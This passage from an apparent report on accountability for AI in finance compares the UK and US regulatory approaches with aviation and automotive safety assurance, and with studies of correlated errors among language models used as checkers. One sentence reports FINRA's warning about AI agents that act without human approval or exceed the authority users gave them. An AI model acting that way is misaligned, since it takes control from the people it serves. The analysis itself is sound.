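British regulators have so far relied on these general duties instead of writing separate ones for AI. According to the law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the agency did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules". In evidence quoted by the software vendor Aveni, another FCA official, David Geale, said individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm AI causes to consumers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators also saw no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI, and the responsibility is likely to fall on whoever runs a firm's operations.

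The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, the committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on matters including the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Reuters (2026) described this as a question of how far managers should understand the systems they oversee.

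Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, was then leading a review of AI in retail finance. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, reports that he asked what "reasonable steps" would mean for a manager whose pricing model includes components from elsewhere. He also observed that the existing framework assumes models that rarely change and behave predictably.

His conclusions appeared in July as the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). Mills expects AI to start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits, as well as give advice. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes his finding that the regulatory framework "remains sound". No respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail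 Financial Services* (2026). But Mills endorsed the regime mainly for less autonomous uses of AI, and recommended that the FCA clarify how it applies when decisions are spread across several systems. He also wanted firms to monitor results continuously instead of relying on validation at a single moment. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) adds that greater autonomy and opacity may make it harder to identify who is responsible.

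On 19 October, the FCA published the guidance the committee had asked for, as examples of good and poor practice. *AI in financial services* (2026) draws these examples from the FCA's supervision of firms and its testing programmes. They cover consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). This warning is similar to the PRA's complaint about Abarca and the letter from SABIS.

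Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. David Rundle argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. Others told Law360 that enforcement was likely, after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 companies (*FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*). If both are right, managers could face penalties under a standard they still find unclear.

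On 24 November the FCA published a further page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But these expectations don't bring a technology company's executives into the Senior Managers Regime, because the regime covers people who work for firms that the regulators have authorised.

The government has been trying to make the regime less burdensome. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification part from statute, so that regulators could design a lighter replacement, and reducing the number of senior posts that need approval in advance. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps.

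In the United States, FINRA similarly treats its rules as technologically neutral. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it warned brokers about AI agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or reason through so many steps that their actions are hard to reconstruct. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do, logging their actions and deciding where a person should intervene. The Market Access Rule would also cover an agent that sends orders to an exchange, so the broker would already need at least one hard restriction on that agent.

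### What a manager can find out

Abarca was well placed to learn more about his supplier, SABIS, which belonged to the same group as TSB. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined the bank. He could have asked for the missing test results or a newer letter.

Suppose the lender in the running example is British. The software vendor is then in the position of SABIS, and the developer of the general-purpose model is like one of the subcontractors. The responsible manager can question the vendor and test the product from the outside, as an American bank would, but has no such leverage over the developer. Even with full access to the model, the lender's staff probably couldn't tell from its parameters which payslip layouts it will misread. The FCA has called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA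 flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*.

The law requires only reasonable steps, so it doesn't punish a manager for failing to do the impossible. This is fair, but if the manager takes every available step and a hidden fault in the model still causes wrongful refusals, no individual may be liable under the regime, because the people who could have found the fault work for the developer. A regulator might answer that it is unreasonable to give an important job to a tool that the firm can't assess. The TSB decision partly supports this view, since the PRA expected Abarca to obtain better assurance before the bank went ahead. Applied strictly, though, it would rule out many uses of general-purpose models that the FCA appears willing to allow.

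### Harm that can be measured in advance

The Market Access Rule avoids the problem of inspecting models. A broker can block an order without knowing anything about the model behind it, because the broker can calculate the possible loss from the order's price and size before the trade takes place.

Even in trading, some harms don't show up in that figure. A program could manipulate a price through a series of small orders, each well within the limits. Brokers have to look for this in their records afterwards, and FINRA has found firms that don't. The limits also apply to each broker separately. If hundreds of funds used the same model and all sold at once on its recommendation, every order might pass its own broker's check while the market fell sharply. The Treasury Committee has called for stress tests of this kind of event, in which automated systems set off a market shock.

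Some of the method carries over to lending. The lender could cap the total amount that its software may approve in a day without a human signature, whichever model the software uses. The cap would protect the lender's money but would not help an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses. A refusal adds nothing to the capped total, and the lender would need to know the applicant's true income, the figure the software misread, to recognise the refusal as wrong.

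The lender could count refusals instead. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a day, normally refuses 300, and sets the software to stop if refusals reach 400. This would catch a sudden breakdown that turned away an extra hundred people a day. But if the model misreads one payslip in 2,000, it makes one such error every two days, and the limit would miss it because the number of refusals varies by far more than that by chance.

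## Aircraft software and the tools used to build it

A broker can block a dangerous order at the last moment because it can calculate what the order might cost. Aircraft manufacturers have to estimate harm much earlier, while designing the aircraft. They work out what would happen if each function failed, and the worse the result, the more evidence they must produce about the software that performs the function. In the United States, they must give this evidence to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of airliner.

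### From consequences to software levels

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and its systems do, such as braking on the runway or showing the pilots their airspeed. They then work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and sort the resulting "failure conditions" into five classes. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA advises manufacturers to do this early and to update the assessment as the design develops. At the level of the whole aircraft, the failure conditions don't depend on how engineers build the function. For example, losing the brakes is equally dangerous whether a faulty valve or a faulty program causes it.

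The class determines how rare the failure must be. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA puts at about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in the fleet.

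Such rates suit parts that wear out or break, but a programming mistake is present from the first flight, and engineers often can't test a complex system in every possible state. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how carefully a team developed and checked its software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE produced in 2011. It consists mainly of objectives, such as showing that every line of code serves a stated requirement. For some objectives, the person who checks a piece of work can't be the person who wrote it. The software's level depends on the class of the worst failure condition it could contribute to, and the level determines how many objectives apply.

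| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Physical distress, possible injuries, much more work for the crew | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
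| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Under DO-178C, level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives require an independent check. The amount of work increases most from level D to level C. Compliance is voluntary in principle. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA calls the standard an acceptable way to meet the rules but not the only one.

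This rule is role-based, and the manufacturer is the main duty-holder. Nothing in the table depends on the size of the program, the technique behind it or the company that wrote it. A program of a few hundred lines can be level A, and a large entertainment system can be level E if its failure can't affect anything else.

### One tool, two qualification levels

Software teams also use tools to generate code, run tests and search for mistakes. These tools don't run on the aircraft, but a faulty one can put an error into the aircraft's software or fail to reveal an existing error. DO-330, a companion standard to DO-178C, describes how to "qualify" a tool, which means producing evidence that a team can depend on it for a particular job.

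According to FAS, a forum of aviation software specialists, a team needs to qualify a tool only when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. If engineers check all the output themselves, they should catch the tool's mistakes the same way they would catch a colleague's.

DO-178C sorts the uses that do need qualification by three criteria, which LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, sets out in a technical briefing:

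- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing a different check or a development step.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the team doesn't use its result to justify dropping anything else.

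The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 requires the most evidence and TQL-5 the least.

| Use of the tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

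Suppose a company writing level A flight-control software buys a program that searches the code for overflows, which are calculations whose result is too large for the computer to store. The program replaces engineers who read the code looking for overflows. The company still runs all its tests, including those that feed extreme values into the software. The program could miss an overflow, but the company has dropped no other work because of it, so criterion 3 applies and the program needs TQL-5.

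A year later the program has an excellent record, and the company decides that a clean result justifies skipping the tests with extreme values. The program version and the code are the same, but criterion 2 now applies, so the program needs TQL-4. Some invented numbers show why. If the program misses one overflow in 50, the tests miss one in 10, and the misses are unrelated, one overflow in 500 gets past both. Without the tests, one in 50 gets through, ten times as many.

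The company then has to produce more evidence, including a Tool Qualification Plan, which is unnecessary at TQL-5 according to FAS's *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020). Another FAS paper explains that the company may also have to qualify the tools that the program's makers used to build and test it, if nobody verified what those tools produced. For a checking tool qualified under the previous edition of the standard, the FAA lets a company continue with its old qualification process at TQL-5, but at TQL-4 the company should requalify the tool under DO-330.

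If the company also let the program rewrite faulty lines it found, and nobody verified the new lines, criterion 1 would apply and the program would need TQL-1. If the aircraft software were level C, the program would need only TQL-5 for either kind of checking, because the possible consequences are less severe.

A vendor can't guarantee that its tool will only be used under criterion 3, because a customer can cancel a test without telling the vendor, which turns a criterion 3 use into a criterion 2 use. LDRA's statement that its own product is a criterion 3 tool, and therefore always needs TQL-5, is true of the use the company has in mind.

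DO-330's criteria fit the lending software well, though lenders don't use them. Extraction resembles criterion 1, since a misread salary goes straight into the recommendation. The final check resembles criterion 3 as long as staff still review refusals by hand. If the lender stops those reviews because the automated check finds so few problems, the check becomes more important and would need stronger evidence. Most of the banking and trading rules described so far would not require anyone to record that change as a new use of the model.

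### How Boeing classified MCAS

All these duties depend on the class that engineers assign to each failure at the start, and on the Boeing 737 MAX that class was wrong. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 aboard.

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose further up when it was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS could act on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On both flights, one sensor read far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose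 down although the aircraft's attitude was normal.

Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes on the Lion Air flight, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB examined how Boeing had assessed this kind of failure.

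Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, correct it and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. When test pilots tried this in a simulator, Boeing simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the false sensor reading that might cause it. In a real aircraft, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, which is the warning for a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The accident crews had to interpret all of this at once.

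The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, worked out which switches would cut power to the stabiliser motor, and landed safely. But Malaysiakini reports that Boeing's assessment allowed three seconds for a response, while Indonesian investigators found that both Lion Air crews took about eight. The Ethiopian crew also used the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level.

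MCAS had also become more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. According to the final Indonesian report, which AirInsight quotes, Boeing also raised the maximum stabiliser movement for each command to 2.5 degrees. When Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 to improve handling near a stall at low speed, it had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the classification at "major".

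Investigators disagree somewhat about how thorough that reassessment was. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator work included MCAS moving the stabiliser to its limit. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or look at repeated activations. The FAA commissioned a Joint Authorities Technical Review by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not consistently updated the functional hazard assessment as MCAS changed, and had not adequately reviewed its design assumptions. Neither the NTSB nor the Indonesian findings describe a test that combined repeated activations with the alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

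The "major" classification meant that Boeing did not have to carry out a fault tree analysis, which, according to the Indonesian report, was required only for hazardous or catastrophic failures. In a fault tree, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards through everything that could cause it. Starting from "MCAS lowers the nose by mistake", they would have found almost immediately that a single faulty sensor could cause it. A catastrophic classification would also have required that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, which this design could hardly have satisfied. When the FAA (2022) explained why it had let the MAX return to service, the first safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the stabiliser.

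The mistake was in the requirements for MCAS, so more careful programming would probably not have prevented the crashes. MCAS responded to a high sensor reading as Boeing had specified, and a team could have met every DO-178C objective for checking code against requirements and still produced the same behaviour. The classification gave Boeing less reason to look for mistakes in the requirements.

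It isn't clear that a model-based rule would have done better. MCAS extended an existing function in the flight control computer, so it would have fallen below a threshold based on the size or novelty of software. It became dangerous because it was allowed to do more. A role-based rule can deal with this if it counts an increase in authority as a new role and requires the manufacturer to repeat the assessment. The same would apply to an AI agent that a company first allows to draft payments and later allows to send them.

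### Who approved the classification

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people at the manufacturer. At Boeing, an internal organisation made many of the approvals and findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf, and a dedicated FAA office supervised it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that most aviation authorities delegate in some form, and that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays closely involved.

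The FAA did not stay closely involved with MCAS. The review found that the agency knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The FAA's supervising office may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of important technical features. Reviewers also heard of signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees acting for the FAA. Under American bank guidance, by contrast, a validator was supposed to have no stake in the outcome.

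Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not submit certification documents about the changes to MCAS. FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the changes, but Courthouse News, covering the same investigation, reports that certification engineers and the officials who approve pilot training said they did not. MCAS had also been dropped from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it.

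A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This is a more serious criticism of the method than a finding of rule-breaking would have been. Each later step took the hazard class as given, and the company that chose it would have had to pay for the extra work if it had chosen a higher one.

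The FAA has since tightened the method with an August 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, that standardises how manufacturers assess systems including flight controls. In the accompanying guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers that rely on pilots to correct a failure to verify that pilots will recognise it and can respond in time. If pilots can't, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. But the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If specialists judge that a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may still assume for its analysis that pilots respond correctly.

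### Machine learning in the aircraft and on the ground

DO-178C suits software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. They break each requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to particular lines of code, then test the code against them. The behaviour of a system trained to recognise runways from camera images comes instead from perhaps millions of learned parameters. An engineer can trace the code that multiplies these parameters to a requirement, but no requirement explains why any particular parameter has its value.

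The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules to fill this gap. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which leaves much of aviation to the sector's own safety rules. EASA still described it as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The agency had also published a proposed third issue of its AI guidance in June.

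EASA sorts AI systems into levels by what they do and how closely people are involved. Level 0 systems automatically gather and analyze information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by helping a pilot interpret a situation. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels describe workflow roles, so the same trained model could appear at more than one of them.

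But the evidence EASA wants is partly about the model. EASA asks how the manufacturer selected and labelled the training data, whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and how well the model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. It asks because the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated" from its data and the learning process. The role determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs, but some of that evidence has to come from whoever trained the model. An avionics company that trains its own runway detector can provide it, but one that builds on another developer's general-purpose model may not be able to, just as the lending vendor can't answer a bank's questions about training data.

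According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, NPA 2025-07 covers levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning: supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA intends to cover generative AI, hybrid systems and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) later. It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

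The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance distinguishes components that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The second kind is harder to assure because its behaviour can change after approval. The FAA's software guidance recognises supplements to DO-178C for three development techniques, but machine learning isn't one of them. A manufacturer can propose its own way of showing that a learned component is safe, and the FAA would have to decide whether to accept it.

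For now, a manufacturer can most easily install a learned component whose failure has no effect on safety, such as one that recommends films to passengers. DO-178C sets no objectives for such a component, though the manufacturer has to show that it can't interfere with anything important. The next most promising candidates are models that are trained on examples and either assist pilots or act under their supervision. EASA has drafted specifications for these but not adopted them. No comparable draft covers generative models that help control an aircraft, or any learned system that flies one with little human supervision.

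Generative models can already help build aircraft software on the ground. Under EASA's position, which is close to the logic of DO-330, an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if an organisation relies on unverified output for safety-related work. A team could therefore have a language model draft level A code if the team checks the result as thoroughly as any other level A code. To skip those checks, the team would have to qualify the model at TQL-1. That would require detailed evidence of how the model was developed, which the avionics company doesn't have and the model's developer never set out to produce.

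## Reusing a component in a new role

MCAS became dangerous after Boeing extended it to new flight conditions and gave it more authority. An unchanged component can also become dangerous when engineers reuse it in a product with different requirements, as happened with the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5, the European launcher that succeeded Ariane 4, first flew on 4 June 1996. It veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres and broke up. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a software function the rocket didn't need in flight.

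The function ran inside the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5's unit was practically the same as Ariane 4's. Before launch, the function aligned the unit's instruments with gravity and true north, which took 45 minutes or more. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, Ariane 4's engineers wanted to be able to restart it without repeating the alignment, so they kept the function running until about 40 seconds after lift-off in a normal launch. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

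The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the number below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large to convert.

The programmers had identified seven variables for which such a conversion could fail, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

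The rocket carried a backup inertial unit with identical hardware and software. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. That made sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably still be working. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

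After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure on the ground by running the software with the real trajectory. The project could have done the same beforehand, but it used simulated inertial units in its full system tests, partly because it considered the real ones already qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in relying on that qualification or on previous use on Ariane 4. It also noted that the unit's specification listed no operational restrictions, and wrote that a "declaration of limitation" stating them should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

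A one-line note that the unit works only while this number stays at or below 32,767 would have been enough to cover the faulty conversion. An inventory of workflow roles might not have helped, because the unit had the same job on both rockets, measuring motion. A role-based rule would have caught the problem only if it treated the operating conditions as part of the role.

### Parts built before anyone knows their use

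Car manufacturers routinely face this problem because their suppliers sell the same chip or program to many customers, and often design it before any customer orders it. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a safety manual from the chip maker Microchip, describes it as a safety-related element that its supplier did not develop for a specific vehicle system.

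The supplier starts by assuming a plausible use, such as controlling power steering. It works out what could go wrong in that use and derives safety requirements for the part. Each requirement has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Like aircraft software levels, ASILs depend on the possible consequences of a failure. The supplier then builds and tests the part against the requirements and records all its assumptions.

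The certification company Intertek (2026) lists the resulting documents. They include assumptions of use, such as timing limits and safety mechanisms that the rest of the vehicle must provide, and assumptions about the environment, such as electrical interfaces. A safety manual explains how to integrate, configure and test the part.

The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle system, must then compare these assumptions with the real vehicle. The chip maker Microchip requires integrators to fulfil every assumption it lists. Suppose the manual for a steering chip assumes that a separate circuit will cut power to the motor within 20 milliseconds of a fault, but the integrator measures 35. According to Renesas, another chip maker, a mismatch like this leads to an impact analysis. The integrator might find that 35 milliseconds is still safe because the wheels can't turn far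 in that time. Otherwise, it has to install a faster circuit or have the supplier change the chip. Until the mismatch is resolved, the supplier's evidence does not show that the chip is safe in that car.

This arrangement gives each company a duty it has the knowledge to carry out. The supplier is responsible for what the part does under the stated conditions, and the integrator is responsible for whether those conditions hold. The arrangement can be hard to apply when several companies stand between the chip maker and the carmaker, because the carmaker can't check conditions that a company in between didn't pass on. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) examines this difficulty.

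### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Building a part to level D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two parts that each meet a lower level. For example, they can replace one level D requirement with two at level B. *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), an industry presentation, considers a motor that is safe when off. Engineers could install two controllers and let the motor run only when both enable it, so it would start by mistake only if both failed.

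ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines the method as requiring "sufficient independence" between the two parts. If engineers can't show that independence, both parts inherit the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), and the company has to build two level D parts instead of one. The industry presentation notes that the two parts nearly always have different designs. Two copies of the same part would share every design mistake, as Ariane 5's inertial units did.

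Engineers have a simple formula for how much a common-cause failure reduces the benefit of a second part. In lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines β (beta) as the share of a part's failures that come from a cause affecting all the parts. If each of two parts fails with probability p, it fails for its own reasons with probability (1−β)p, and a shared cause disables both with probability βp. The probability that both fail is therefore approximately:

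P ≈ (1−β)²p² + βp

The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers failures with a shared cause. If p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.00000081 and the second is 0.0001, which add up to about one in 9,900. If the parts were fully independent, the probability would be p², or one in a million. Shared causes make a double failure about 100 times as likely, even though they account for only a tenth of failures.

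Adding a third part of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, because almost all of it comes from the second term. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation by Jones (2025), makes the same point about redundant systems in general. It puts common-cause failures at typically one tenth of all failures, which is the value of β used here. Rausand reports somewhat lower values from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which the car standard derives. These are 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves.

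ISO 26262 doesn't use this formula to decide whether engineers may split a requirement, and it doesn't allow splitting for targets on random hardware failures. The formula leaves out causes that disable only some parts of a group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that the formula may be useful when data are scarce or a simple approach is enough.

Different designs can still share a weak component. According to the NRC, the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998. Having two ways to drive the pumps would have protected the plant against a power failure, but not against a problem with the packing.

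### The same model as author and checker

In the lending software, the same model does the extraction and the checking, so both steps can fail on the same payslip. The check might still catch some mistakes because its instructions differ or because the model's output varies randomly, so β may be less than 1, but the lender has no reason to expect a value as low as 0.1. By the logic of ISO 26262, the lender shouldn't count the check as a second independent part, and the extraction step would have to be reliable enough on its own.

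The vendor could use another company's model for the check. How much this would help depends on whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models answering 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions.

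For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. In the résumé test, the models' ratings tended to deviate from human ratings in the same direction.

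Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A vendor that chooses two of the best models on the market may therefore get less independence than from two weaker ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as checkers by using one model's answers to grade the others. The checkers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the checker's own company.

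The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so it is not a value of β, which concerns how often both are wrong. Both quantities matter if the lender accepts a salary only when two models extract the same amount, because an error then gets through only if both misread the payslip in the same way. The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem, since people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting, and human test-takers choose those too.

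Later studies measured how often models fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time. Kohli calculated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

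Some of these sentence pairs were ambiguous enough to divide the annotators, so a "wrong" answer may only mean disagreement with a narrow majority. But Kohli found similar overlap on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found less overlap on the same benchmark, with ten models worth about 3.5 independent ones and an average correlation of 0.21. Models that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A different model was therefore a better checker than a retrained copy, but still far from independent.

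In October, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported stronger agreement on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

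If two models each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both fail with probability p² + rp(1−p). The table assumes that a lender receives 1,000 applications a day, each with one payslip, and that each of the two models misreads one payslip in 1,000.

| Relationship between the two models' errors | Both misread the same payslip | How often at this lender |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | Every 1,000 days |
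| β = 0.1, as in the engineering example | 1 in 9,900 | Every 10 days |
| Correlation of 0.21, as in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 1 in 4,800 | Every 5 days |
| Correlation of 0.39, as Kohli found | 1 in 2,600 | Every 2 to 3 days |
| Identical | 1 in 1,000 | Every day |

The correlations in the table come from tests that the models found difficult. They might be higher or lower for rare mistakes on payslips, so the lender would have to measure the correlation on its own payslips. If both models failed on one payslip in 2,600, the lender would need about 26,000 payslips with known salaries to expect ten examples. The choice of models could make a large difference, since the correlation between pairs in Kohli's study ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The vendor should therefore look for a pair whose errors rarely overlap. A check that doesn't use a language model might work better still, such as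 comparing the extracted salary with the employer's electronic payroll record.

### Assumptions of use for a general-purpose model

Under the car industry's method, the developer would write down its assumptions about how the model will be used, and the vendor would check them against the lending software. It is unclear whether a developer can state these assumptions precisely enough.

Chip makers show that a supplier doesn't have to foresee every use. The same chip might control a window or a brake, and its maker only has to state the conditions under which its safety claims hold. A model developer could likewise limit its claims to a fixed version of the model, certain languages and scans above a certain resolution. It could also require the vendor to provide protection that the model lacks, such as an independent check of every extracted figure or human review of every refusal. Renesas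 lists assumptions of this kind for software, including safety mechanisms that the wider system must supply. The vendor could verify all of these conditions without seeing inside the model. EU law already makes developers give some documentation to companies that build on their models, so stating these conditions would extend an existing practice.

The weakness in this argument is that nobody knows exactly where a language model stops working, whereas a chip has a specified function and its maker can usually state its limits. Ariane 5's inertial unit also had an exact limit, which engineers could have compared with the planned trajectory. With a language model, two payslips may meet every stated condition on language and resolution, but the model may read one correctly and misread the other because of an unusual column layout. A developer could state that documents should resemble the training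 data, but the vendor hasn't seen that data and can't check.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctions. It expressly excludes "nominal performance", ISO's term for how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A model that misreads an unusual payslip may be working exactly as built. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by a working sensor or recognition program that isn't good enough for the situation.

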